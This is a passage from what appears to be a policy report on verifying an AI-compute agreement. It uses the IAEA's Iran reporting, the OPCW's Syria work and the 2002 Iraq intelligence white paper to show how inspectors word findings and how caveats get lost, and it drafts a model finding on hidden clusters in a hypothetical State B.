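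The IAEA also dates its last good estimate, which is that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. By the agency's usual measure, the 440.9 kg would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg. The rest of the estimate is based partly on how the plants had operated in the past.

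The agency immediately adds that it cannot say anything about the stockpile's current size, composition or location. Without this warning, giving the figure to a decimal place would be seriously misleading, because a figure that was accurate to within a few kilograms in June 2025 could be wrong by hundreds a year later.

### Losing track of material

That June, Director General Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the declared material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). *Continuity of knowledge* is an unbroken record that connects the material in a container today with the material that inspectors measured earlier. Inspectors maintain it with seals, cameras and repeated measurements so they don't have to start over at every visit.

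Restoring the record of nuclear material is harder than resuming inspections. Suppose inspectors return to Iran and find 400 of the 441 kg of the most highly enriched uranium. Weighing what they find cannot show whether the other 41 kg is under rubble, leaked out during the bombing, or is in a secret plant.

Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, are an even bigger problem. The IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles them. It could count the centrifuges Iran showed it, but it wouldn't know how many there should be.

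The IAEA's annual conclusion for 2025 separated the Iranian facilities it could check from those it could not. El Balad's *مصير مجهول لليورانيوم* reports that the agency found no indication of diversion at facilities unaffected by the June 2025 attacks, and concluded that declared material there had remained in peaceful activities. The agency drew no conclusion about material at the damaged facilities. Separate findings preserved the information inspectors had collected, which a single verdict on Iran would have discarded.

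The June report also mentions a lead that nobody has been able to follow up. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency described the traffic and asked to inspect the tunnels, but did not speculate about what the vehicles were doing. It was right to report the lead this way. The images alone aren't evidence of diversion, but the search can't be considered clean until the lead is resolved.

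### The reports that followed

The IAEA's next report on Iran came before the Board's September meeting. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western governments, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in that reporting period. Governments voting on the Board, not the inspectors, had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The Board repeatedly put off telling the Security Council, then voted to do so in September 2026.

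Before the November report, inspectors returned to Bushehr and carried out an inspection from September 12 to 15. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) quotes Iran as saying it kept inspectors out elsewhere because the American president repeatedly threatened to attack its nuclear facilities.

The agency was now "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors can therefore know little more about a declared plant than they would about a secret one. An agreement on AI compute should require State B to declare each cluster's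 coordinates, and its inspectorate should count a cluster as declared only after someone has seen it.

Apart from the phrase "increasingly concerned", the IAEA's language hardly changed in five months. In June, September and November, it called the situation a matter of "proliferation concern" requiring attention "with the utmost urgency". Once an agency has used that last phrase, it has no stronger one for when the situation gets worse, whereas it could have raised a numerical estimate.

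The November report's wording avoided the common mistake of treating a failure to verify as proof of a violation. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's condensed version of the report, told readers that it did not prove Iran had diverted material to weapons and that the agency was saying only that it could not verify that Iran had not. An Iranian outlet has an obvious reason to stress this, but it is correct.

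### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared a chemical weapons program, and international teams oversaw the removal and destruction of the declared stocks. The OPCW then spent a decade trying to establish whether Syria had declared everything, and repeatedly reported that the declaration could not be considered "accurate and complete".

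The OPCW's statement on Syria is stronger than the IAEA's on Iran. The IAEA says that it cannot check, whereas the OPCW had checked and found things the declaration did not explain. By late 2024, its experts had raised 26 issues with Syria and closed only seven. An inspectorate can call a declaration incomplete after finding just one serious discrepancy, even if it doesn't know what is missing or where.

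The statement is weak because it covers anything from poor record-keeping to a hidden arsenal. The OPCW said that the open issues involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared, which made an innocent explanation harder to believe. But "large" had no published definition, and a reader who saw much the same sentence month after month could easily stop paying attention.

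Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors in. In 2025, OPCW teams began visiting sites, collecting documents and interviewing people who had worked on the program. The organisation said it had information about more than 100 sites that might have been involved in chemical weapons work, beyond those Assad's government had declared.

That figure supports the OPCW's refusal to accept the declaration, but it counts suspected sites, some of which may turn out to have had a minor role or none. It also shows how little the old formula, "cannot be considered accurate and complete", revealed about scale, since those words would have been equally true if Syria had left out one laboratory or a hundred sites.

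The Syrian case is also unusual because inspectors eventually got to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. If the OPCW had recorded how many undeclared sites it expected to find, it could now compare that estimate with the results and learn how much to trust its methods elsewhere.

### Why inspectorates avoid numbers

Fairness is probably the strongest reason not to publish a probability for each member state, since the figure could look like an accusation. The IAEA sets its detection goals for a state according to the state's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has already drawn about it. The agency says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

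Inspectors also lack the data to calculate how likely they are to find a secret plant. They can calculate how likely they are to notice that a known quantity of uranium is missing from a store, because they know how many containers there are and how well their instruments work. For secret plants, they would need to know how many have existed, including those nobody found, and they have no record comparable to a vet's record of past outbreaks.

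Publishing detailed figures could also help a state cheat. If State B learned that inspectors had an 80% chance of detecting smuggled chips but only a 20% chance of detecting chips kept back from before the agreement, it would know that keeping chips back was less likely to be detected.

Finally, governments can't easily bargain over a fixed sentence. In June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. According to Tabnak, Donald Trump declared the memorandum finished three weeks later. Throughout, the agency could keep to its usual wording on Iran without appearing to help or hinder the talks. If it had published a probability, both governments would have had reason to press for a different one, and any small change would have looked political.

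Standard wording also makes it easy to notice when the agency's assessment changes. When Morocco received the broader conclusion for the first time in 2024, regular readers of the agency's reports could see at once that its assessment had changed.

### What the formulas leave out

Some critics want more facts rather than probabilities. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) says the June report on Iran told governments less about where the enriched uranium might be than Grossi had told journalists. The June report also left out several other sites where the institute thinks the material could be buried, and described damaged facilities only as "affected". The institute wants the Board to order fuller reporting, including on signs that Iran is recovering material or equipment.

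This criticism is mostly fair. The IAEA has reason to be careful with unconfirmed information, and inspectors who publish everything they see may lose access or reveal their methods. But if the director general can discuss the likely locations in an interview, governments should be able to read about them in the report, with whatever caveats he would attach.

The same formula can describe a routine evaluation or a serious investigation, and someone who reads only the formula cannot tell which is meant. Crisis Group records that in September 2020 Grossi told the Board that evaluations regarding undeclared material in Iran "continue". His inspectors were then pursuing the two locations of concern. In 2025, the agency was likewise still evaluating 63 states, including Ukraine, where it had found no cause for concern.

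The broader conclusion also sounds more certain than any search can justify. If each of the 75 conclusions had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there would be about a 53% chance that at least one was wrong. The IAEA's error rate may well be lower, but it states the conclusion without acknowledging that it could be wrong.

Reports of the inspectors' effort don't fill this gap. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025. These are worldwide totals, in which an image of a city under no suspicion counts as much as an image of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan.

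The reasons for avoiding numbers apply more to priors and final probabilities than to detection power. An inspectorate could treat states equally by measuring detection power on the same scale for every state. Differences between states would then reflect access and geography rather than how much the inspectors trusted each government. To avoid helping a state cheat, the inspectorate could publish one rough range of detection power for each size of facility and give the details to member governments in confidence. Those details might still leak, so they would have to exclude anything that would show State B where to hide a facility.

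The lack of data is the hardest objection to answer, because a rough range with no evidence to support it would be worse than no range. But the IAEA already sets targets for detecting individual steps on a path. If it has some basis for judging whether it meets them, it could use that basis to start forming an estimate, and describe it in words where a number would be misleading.

### Which practices would suit AI compute

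An inspectorate for AI compute could follow the IAEA's practice of requiring a minimum level of access for each conclusion, and the agreement should set those levels before inspections begin. For example, it might let inspectors draw a conclusion about undeclared clusters only if they had electricity records from every grid operator and could visit any site they asked to see.

State B would fail that test, because the verifier had records from only four of the six operators and could not enter two military bases. The inspectorate would then report on the declared clusters and withhold its conclusion about undeclared ones, while an intelligence service with the same evidence could still report a 4% chance that undeclared clusters exist. Both could be right, because the inspectorate would be applying a rule about what State B owes its partners, while the service would be estimating what is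 there.

Setting separate conditions for each conclusion would also transfer well. The inspectorate could say what it would need to see before giving assurance about each of three things: declared clusters, undeclared clusters and the work the chips are doing. State B would then know what cooperation each conclusion requires.

Path analysis could also work with little change. The specialists would list the ways to assemble a hidden cluster, such as keeping back old chips, smuggling new ones or removing some from a declared data center. They could use a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents as their example and estimate how long each route to it would take. Unlike nuclear specialists, they would have to revise the example often as chips and algorithms improved.

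The conclusion about declared material is harder to copy because it depends on accounting. The IAEA compares later reports and measurements with a state's initial report. Chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium, since an inspector can count them and each can carry a serial number. But many of the chips sold before an agreement began would be hard to locate. Until inspectors had established a starting inventory, they could confirm the chips State B showed them but could not rule out others.

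Even perfect accounting would prove less for chips than for uranium. To make a bomb from declared uranium, a state usually has to move the material or process it further, and inspectors can look for either. A chip can train a banned model without leaving its rack and look the same afterwards. A finding that all declared chips are present would therefore not show whether State B had used them as agreed, and the inspectorate would need a separate way to monitor what the chips are used for.

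Inspectors would also be less likely to discover old violations. Uranium particles can reveal a secret nuclear site years later, but State B could dismantle a cluster, sell the chips and leave an ordinary hall with a large power connection. The inspectorate should therefore be more reluctant than the IAEA to give assurance about years in which it had little access.

But a gap in the record would matter for less time with chips than with uranium. Iran's enriched uranium will be just as usable in ten years, so the IAEA has to account for it no matter how long its inspectors are kept out. If inspectors lost track of 20,000 of State B's chips, most of them would probably be out of service within a few years.

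## Keeping caveats intact when a judgment is summarised, published or revised

Most people will read someone else's version of a verifier's finding on State B, however carefully the verifier words the original. An official shortens it for the minister, a press office rewrites it for the public, and a newspaper picks one line for the headline. Any of them can drop a caveat without meaning to mislead. Two American cases, from 2002 and 2025, show how this happens.

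### The Iraq estimate and its public version

Britain's Iraq Inquiry dates the classified American National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons to October 1, 2002. Three days later, the CIA published a "white paper" based on it, about a week before Congress voted on whether to authorise war.

The table's classified wording comes from the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, which reprints extracts that the White House released in July 2003. The public wording comes from the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The stockpile sentence comes instead from the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, an account of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report.

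| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" |
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs" | Missing from the key judgments. Later in the paper, such information "is yet to be uncovered" |
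| "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", it is probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" |
| "in the view of most agencies, Baghdad is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" | "most analysts assess Iraq is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" |
| Without foreign material, probably no nuclear weapon until "2007 to 2009" | Probably none until "the last half of the decade" |

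Officials told the Senate committee that they had removed "we" "purely for stylistic reasons", because they expected the public to take the paper as the view of the whole government. They could have written "US intelligence agencies judge" instead. "We judge" is vague about likelihood, but it shows readers that the claim is an opinion.

The change in the second row is more serious because it turns a statement about the limits of what analysts could see ("We are seeing only a portion") into a claim about what exists in Iraq ("Baghdad hides large portions"). In the same way, "our search could have missed a cluster in State B" might become "State B is hiding clusters".

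The white paper also understated the dissent. Its phrase "most analysts" suggested that a few individuals disagreed, but the State Department's entire intelligence bureau had written that Iraq's nuclear activities did not add up to "a compelling case" that it was pursuing a full weapons program.

The paper used the same phrase for the claim that Iraq probably intended a drone to deliver biological agents. The Air Force's intelligence director had disagreed, judging from the drone's small size that it was probably meant mainly for reconnaissance. According to the committee, his agency had primary responsibility for technical analysis of such aircraft. Counting analysts therefore concealed that the people best placed to judge disagreed with the claim.

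The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) also found that the white paper omitted a box of confidence levels, including "low confidence" about whether Saddam Hussein would secretly attack the United States or share weapons with al-Qaeda. The white paper also added that Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the US Homeland". A committee aide said that neither George Tenet, the CIA's director, nor Stuart Cohen, who had overseen the estimate, knew who had inserted those words.

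Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, slightly overstated the pattern when he said the changes "broke all in one direction", towards a more dangerous Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the white paper also left out some alarming claims, such as that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The white paper was also only partly a summary of the estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, the historian Prados reports a draft from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate. Officials later merged this draft with declassified parts of the estimate.

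Better editing would not have made the estimate right. The National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004) quotes Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, calling the estimate's assessments "unreasonable and largely unsupported by the available evidence". Both versions stated without caveat that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons". The agencies also had high confidence that they were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs", which left little room for the possibility that the undetected portions did not exist.

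### "Low confidence" after the strikes on Iran

On June 22, 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Within hours, President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* notes that the intelligence agencies had not yet released any formal assessment.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued a preliminary classified report the next day, and somebody leaked it. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) cited two people familiar with the report as saying that the strikes had set the program back only a few months. The Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests* put the delay at less than six months. The DIA had low confidence in its judgment and had not coordinated it with other agencies.

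Some accounts omitted the "low confidence" label, while others used it to dismiss the report. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, says CNN's first story left the label out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed that the report was "preliminary" and "low confidence", according to Fortune. NOTUS's *White House Says Leaked U.S. Intelligence on Iran Strikes Is ‘Flat-Out Wrong’* reports that the White House press secretary went further and called the report "flat-out wrong". Fox News noted that the label is common on initial assessments.

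The DIA's low confidence that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed only briefly was not evidence of a long delay. Officials who cited that low confidence to discredit the DIA gave no confidence level for their own judgments. The CIA's director said that the program had been "severely damaged", and the Director of National Intelligence said that its sites would "take years to rebuild". Just Security objects that officials cited new intelligence without saying how good the sources' access was, whether anything corroborated them, or how confident analysts were. If stating doubt makes a judgment easier to dismiss than one with no stated basis, agencies will have a reason to stop stating it.

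Later assessments were closer to the DIA's. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reported that before the strikes, American agencies had thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they put it at nine months to a year. The difference is three to nine months, so the DIA's early figure was about right or a little low.

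However, these figures come from unnamed sources, who said some assessments differed from the broad consensus. Nobody had verified where Iran's highly enriched uranium was, and the killing of Iranian scientists may have caused delays that are hard to measure. One successful early estimate doesn't show that low-confidence judgments are usually right.

Part of the dispute was about scope. "Set back by months" and "years to rebuild" could both have been true, though few readers would have guessed this from the headlines. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and these could take years to rebuild. But a country that still has enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs may not need to rebuild all three plants to make a bomb. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) described the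 same combination a year later, with key sites badly damaged and possibly enough uranium left for ten bombs.

### Four safeguards and their costs

One safeguard is for a report's authors to write its summary, since they know which caveats affect the conclusion. This would not have been enough in 2002, because the National Intelligence Council helped produce both Iraq documents. Someone should also compare the summary with the full report sentence by sentence and record who made each change and why. The Senate's staff spent a year investigating the Iraq documents and still could not fully explain how they came to differ.

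The comparison takes time, which is a problem when a minister wants an answer within the hour. Analysts may also write a summary too long or too cautious to be useful, in which case the minister's staff will write their own.

Another safeguard is to put the caveat in the sentence it limits. The Iraq estimate shows that position alone isn't enough, since "although we have little specific information" was in the same sentence as the stockpile figure and an editor still cut it. The caveat has to be hard to remove. Compare these two sentences about State B:

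> We found no undeclared clusters, although our search could have missed some.

> Our search would have caught about six in ten clusters of just over 10,000 H100-equivalents, and it caught none.

An editor can remove the caveat from the first sentence by ending it at the comma. The editor would have to rewrite the second sentence to make it sound more reassuring, and so would be more likely to notice that the meaning has changed.

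Since ICD 203 keeps confidence levels and likelihoods in separate sentences, a label like "low confidence" will always be easy to drop from a summary. The writer can instead put the reason for the doubt in the same sentence as the judgment. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the DIA relied only on satellite images and intercepted communications. If so, it could have written, "From satellite images and intercepted communications alone, we estimate a delay of a few months." A sentence can hold only one or two reasons for doubt before it becomes unreadable, so the writer has to choose the most important.

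Dissents should appear beside the judgment they dispute. Page 24 of the Iraq estimate described reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, but the State Department bureau's view that these claims were "highly dubious" was on page 84. Someone who stopped at page 24 would have learned that the agencies could not confirm whether Iraq had obtained any uranium, but not that one of them doubted Iraq had sought it. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* adds that some later reports omitted the bureau's dissent.

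ICD 203 now tells analysts to bring significant disagreements between agencies to their readers' attention, though it does not specify where in a report to put them. Printing every dissent beside the main judgment has a cost too, because a weak minority view can look as credible as the majority's. President Obama faced this problem with the estimates for the compound in Abbottabad. It helps to explain who disagrees, why, and how much it would change the answer. For State B, the verifier could write:

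> We put the chance of a hidden cluster at about 4%. Our electricity specialists put it at about 7%, because they think that State B would generate its own power and that our search had only a 30% chance of success.

A minister can do much more with this than with "most analysts put the chance at about 4%".

None of these measures stops a politician from misquoting the report. On October 7, 2002, President Bush warned that final proof of the Iraqi threat could come as a "mushroom cloud". *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, from Senator Wyden's office, contrasts this with the more moderate judgment about Iraq's nuclear program in the white paper, which was already public. Tenet told Congress in 2004 that he had spoken up when he believed somebody was misconstruing intelligence. But correcting an official privately does not inform people who have already heard the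 speech.

American analysts can complain to an internal ombudsman about bias in analytic reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes no similar way to correct what officials tell the public about those reports. An agreement on AI compute could let its inspectorate publish a short correction whenever an official cites its findings for something they do not support. The inspectorate would have to correct a minister who says "inspectors have proved State B is clean" as readily as one who says "inspectors have caught State B cheating".

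The inspectorate could lose a government's goodwill by issuing corrections, and people may assume that it agrees with any statement it doesn't correct. Correcting only statements that cite its report would reduce both problems. An intelligence service works for the government it would be correcting, so it may only be able to write to the legislature's oversight committee.

### How much to publish

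Inspectorates avoid publishing the details that help a minister judge a search, partly because those details could also help a state cheat. Tenet (2002), in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, gave a similar reason for keeping some judgments about Saddam out of the white paper. He did not want to provide a "blueprint of our intelligence capabilities and shortcomings".

This was a reasonable concern, especially just before a possible war, but acting on it kept important information out of the debate. At a closed hearing, a senior intelligence witness had said that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, but that the chance he would use chemical or biological weapons if the United States attacked first was "pretty high". Tenet released this exchange three days after a senator's request, which suggests that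 at least some of the secrecy had been unnecessary. Keeping the words "we judge" would not have told Saddam anything useful either.

Publishing a gap in detection harms future searches. Suppose State B is equally likely to hide a cluster in the north, where the search would catch 80% of clusters, or in the south, where it would catch 20%. The overall detection probability is 50%, so if the prior probability of a hidden cluster is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 5.3%. If the verifier publishes the regional figures, State B can put its next cluster in the south. The same search would then have a 20% chance of finding it, and finding nothing would lower the probability from 10% to only 8.2%.

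Many caveats carry no such risk because State B already knows them. For example, it knows that it closed two military bases and which grid operators withheld their records. The verifier can publish these facts, and they are among the most important limits on its search. It has more reason to keep secret its detection probabilities for each method or region, the names of informants, and the leads it is still following.

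| Approach | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone can check the reasoning | State B learns where the next search is weakest |
| Public statement with a restricted annex | Decision-makers get the details | The public version may sound more certain than the annex |
| The same, with outside review of the annex | Someone independent can check that the two versions agree | Publication takes longer, and readers have to trust the reviewers |

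When a judgment has a restricted annex, the public version can be less detailed than the annex but should never be more certain. The white paper's first sentence would have broken this rule by expressing more certainty than the restricted version. Under the rule, an annex might give separate detection probabilities for satellite images and electricity records, while the public statement gives only a combined range of 30% to 80%.

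An inspectorate has a further problem because State B, as a party to the agreement, may be entitled to read whatever the other members read. The inspectorate would then have to restrict the annex to a smaller group, which State B could fairly call discriminatory unless the same rule applied to every member. Annexes can also leak, as the DIA's report did, so each sentence should make sense to someone who has not seen the rest.

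Those who control secret material can choose which parts to release. The White House declassified the key judgments of the Iraq estimate in July 2003. According to the National Security Archive (2006), the vice president's chief of staff testified that President Bush had authorised him to give similar information to a reporter ten days earlier. Outside reviewers who had seen the whole document could at least tell the public when a selection was misleading.

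There is some evidence that outsiders can also push back against excessive secrecy. News reports citing Senate sources said that the CIA first wanted to black out about half of the Senate committee's report on Iraq. After a month of argument, the figure fell to 16%. That final share may have been too high or too low, but the CIA had clearly asked for more secrecy than it could defend.

The Senate committee's comparison of the Iraq documents came out 21 months after the white paper, too late to affect the decision to go to war. Reviewers of findings on State B should therefore see both versions before publication, and publish a one-line verdict on whether the public version overstates what the annex supports. The delay should be tolerable if they have only a few days and do not redo the analysis. For most findings on a country like State B, a public statement with a reviewed annex seems the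 best of the three approaches.

### When a finding goes out of date

A verifier can set an expiry date for a finding by working out when the risk will exceed what its government will accept. State B's risk after a clean search was 4.3%. If there is a 3% chance each year that it builds a new hidden cluster, a government that accepts up to 5% risk will need a new finding after about three months, and one that accepts up to 10% will need one after about two years.

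Printing the date stops people from quoting a clean result years later as if it were current. But a finding may lapse because the inspectorate ran short of money, and newspapers may still treat the lapse as bad news about State B. The date is also only a rough guide, because the 3% is a guess.

Some events should end a finding before its expiry date. Under ICD 203, analysts should identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change a judgment. For State B, these might include a grid operator refusing to supply records, inspectors losing access to declared sites, or customs officers seizing a large shipment of undeclared chips.

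Losing the records makes it harder to find new clusters, but it may not be evidence that one exists. If the verifier could no longer search at all, the risk would rise by just under three percentage points a year because State B would have more time to build one. An event like this should suspend the finding. A seizure of chips is direct evidence, and this kind of evidence should lead to a new estimate. If a seizure is five times more likely when State B has a hidden cluster than when it doesn't, the risk rises immediately from 4.3% to about 18%.

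Publishing the list in advance makes it harder for anyone to claim that the verifier invented a reason to suspend its finding. But State B could use a complete list to avoid triggering the indicators, so any that depend on secret sources belong in the annex.

When a new report replaces an old one, ICD 203 requires analysts to state how their major judgments compare with those they published before and to explain, without boilerplate, what new information or different reasoning led to them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes that the 2002 Iraq estimate shifted from earlier assessments. Senators about to vote on a war had good reason to ask whether the evidence had changed or only analysts' interpretation of it.

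Revisions are normal, especially after a hurried first report. NATO pilots thought they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks in the 1999 Kosovo war, but according to Just Security, a team on the ground later confirmed only 93 hits, with 26 tanks completely destroyed. An agency that explains such a correction helps readers judge its next early estimate.

An unchanged estimate can need explaining too. When American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb did not change after two months of war in 2026, sources told reporters that this was partly because American strikes had concentrated on conventional military targets. ICD 203 does not require recurring reports, such as daily updates, to say that their judgments are unchanged. That is sensible for a daily update but risky for a negative finding, because readers can't tell whether the verifier searched again and found nothing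 or did not search again. The verifier should state which it was every time.

The body that issued a finding should keep a list of the reports and speeches that relied on it. Revising the finding does little good if a summary of the old version is still in a minister's briefing folder.

### Withdrawing assurance without making an accusation

Suppose that in March, State B's grid operators stop sending electricity records. The verifier can no longer stand by its finding, but it has no new evidence of a hidden cluster. It could write:

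> We are suspending our January finding on undeclared AI compute in State B because we have received no electricity records since March. We have no new evidence that State B has an undeclared cluster. We will issue a new finding once we have received the missing records and inspected any site they call into question.

The IAEA also tells a state what it must do before the agency can give assurance again. The second sentence matters most here, because without it many readers will assume that the verifier found something. It must also be true, so a verifier with a new lead should disclose that a question is open, even if it can't describe the lead in public.

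The verifier should say what caused the problem, if it knows. State B might have ordered the operators to stop, or a storm might have destroyed their equipment. The verifier has to suspend the finding in both cases, but only the order could count against State B.

A withdrawal is easier to keep neutral if it follows automatically from a rule that covers every member. If an inspectorate suspends findings only for governments it distrusts, each suspension will look like an accusation. That is less likely if the inspectorate suspends findings for any member whose records are more than 60 days late, including its largest funders, because a suspension then mostly shows that the records are late.

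State B could exploit this neutrality by cutting off access whenever it wanted to hide something, knowing that the inspectorate would report only a suspension. The agreement should therefore make refusing access itself a violation. Governments could then respond to the refusal, as the United States did when Russia stopped allowing New START inspections, without claiming that State B has a hidden cluster.

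## Drafting and testing a report that no hidden AI compute was found

Suppose the verifier's press office wants to summarize the year's work in State B as "Inspectors confirm that State B has no hidden AI compute." The sentence is easy to quote, but almost every word in it could mislead a minister.

| Words in the draft | What a minister may believe | What the verifier knows |
|---|---|---|
| "Inspectors" | People walked through every place where a cluster could be | Inspectors entered 31 sites, and the rest of the evidence came from satellite images, electricity records and interviews |
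| "confirm" | Somebody has proved it | The search would have missed about four in ten clusters just over the limit |
| "State B" | The search covered the whole country, and perhaps its clusters abroad | The search covered the mainland, and inspectors could not enter two military bases |
| "has" | It is true today | The search ended in December |
| "no" | The chance of a cluster is zero | The chance is at least a few percent for anyone who started at 10% |
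| "hidden" | State B keeps no AI chips secret | State B may legally keep a cluster of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents secret |
| "AI compute" | The search would have noticed any number of chips | The verifier looked only for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents |

The last two faults also make the sentence easy to disprove. If a university in State B has 200 unlisted AI chips, a journalist who finds them can report that the inspectors were wrong, even though the agreement never required the university to declare them.

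Adding a hedge does not fix the draft. "Inspectors believe that State B probably has no hidden AI compute" sounds less certain, but a reader still can't tell how large a cluster the inspectors were looking for, how hard they looked, or what "probably" means.

### Building the replacement

The replacement should open with the scope: "From January to December, we searched the mainland of State B for undeclared clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under one organisation's control. We found none." The 200 chips at the university can no longer make the finding false. Readers who stop there will still overestimate how thorough the search was, so the next sentences have to describe it.

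Those sentences should give what was missing as well as what was done, as in "31 of the 33 sites we asked to see" and "four of the six grid operators". State B refused access to the two bases, but if nobody knows why two grid operators sent no records, the report should not blame State B for that.

The detection and residual probabilities fit best in a table because they differ by cluster size. Each residual probability should appear beside its prior. The table below uses priors of 10% and 30%, so that a trusting minister and a suspicious one can each find a suitable column. It gives every figure as a range, such as an illustrative 80% to 95% for the chance of finding a cluster of 100,000.

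The reason for low confidence gets its own sentence, and so does the count of chips.

A short report has room for only one dissent, so the verifier should choose one that is well-supported and would noticeably change the estimate. Someone on the team might suggest that State B has put its cluster on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that this is technically feasible even for training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. The main obstacle is that large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance. A data center in a mine would be much easier to maintain. An ordinary industrial building would be easier still to use as cover, since equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody will notice staff coming and going. A state with those options would probably not choose the seabed.

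The electricity specialists' dissent about off-grid power is a better choice, because it would nearly double the estimate for the smaller cluster.

The report should end with what would change the estimate and when the estimate expires. For a government that started at 10% and accepts a 5% risk, the estimate for the smaller cluster exceeds that limit after about three months, so the expiry date is March 31. A government that started at 30% is already at 15% and should not rely on the finding. A quarterly date might also suit the inspectors' calendar, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have each member update its register of AI chips at least every 90 days. The verifier could review its finding whenever a new register arrived.

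### The finished report

The text is just under 200 words long, without the table in the middle.

> From January to December, we searched the mainland of State B for undeclared clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under one organisation's control. We found none. We examined satellite images of the whole mainland, interviewed data center staff, obtained records from four of the six grid operators and inspected 31 of the 33 sites we asked to see. State B refused us access to the other two, both military bases.

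| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Chance that our search would have found it | Chance that one exists, if you thought 10% before the search | Chance that one exists, if you thought 30% before the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% (80–95%) | 1% (0.6–2%), almost no chance | 4% (2–8%), almost no chance |
| Just over 10,000 | 60% (30–80%) | 4% (2–7%), almost no chance | 15% (8–23%), very unlikely |

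> We have low confidence in these figures because we have never tested our methods on a cluster that somebody was trying to hide. Our electricity specialists think State B would generate its own power. They put our chance of finding the smaller cluster at 30%, which would raise the 4% to 7% and the 15% to 23%. Up to 60,000 chips are also missing from our count of State B's supply, and some or all of them may be in clusters too small to declare. If State B opened both bases and we found nothing, the 4% would fall to about 2%. If customs officers seized a large shipment of undeclared chips, it could rise to about 18%. This finding expires on March 31.

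The verifier should explain to anyone who will use the table that each row starts from a prior for a cluster of that size alone. A minister who thinks there was a 10% chance of a forbidden cluster of *any* size cannot use the 10% column for both rows and add the results. The sum, about 5%, would be too high because it counts the 10% twice.

### A version for an inspectorate

An inspectorate that may not state a prior has to leave out the last two columns. Suppose its agreement also sets a minimum level of access for each conclusion, as the IAEA's rules do. It could write:

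> From January to December, we searched the mainland of State B for undeclared clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and found none. We draw no conclusion about whether any exist, because we may draw one only if every grid operator sends us its records and we can visit every site we ask to see. Two of the six operators sent no records, and State B refused us access to two military bases. Our search had a 30% to 80% chance of finding a cluster just over 10,000 H100-equivalents, and an 80% to 95% chance of finding one of 100,000. A government that accepts a 5% risk of a cluster just over 10,000 should rely on our search only if it put that risk below about 7% before the search.

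The 7% is a cautious figure because it assumes the search had only a 30% chance of success. If the chance was 60%, a government's starting probability could have been as high as 12%, and if it was 80%, about 21%. The inspectorate doesn't know the search's true chance of success, so it should print the lowest starting probability and give governments the others in the annex.

For the public, the inspectorate could reduce this to one sentence:

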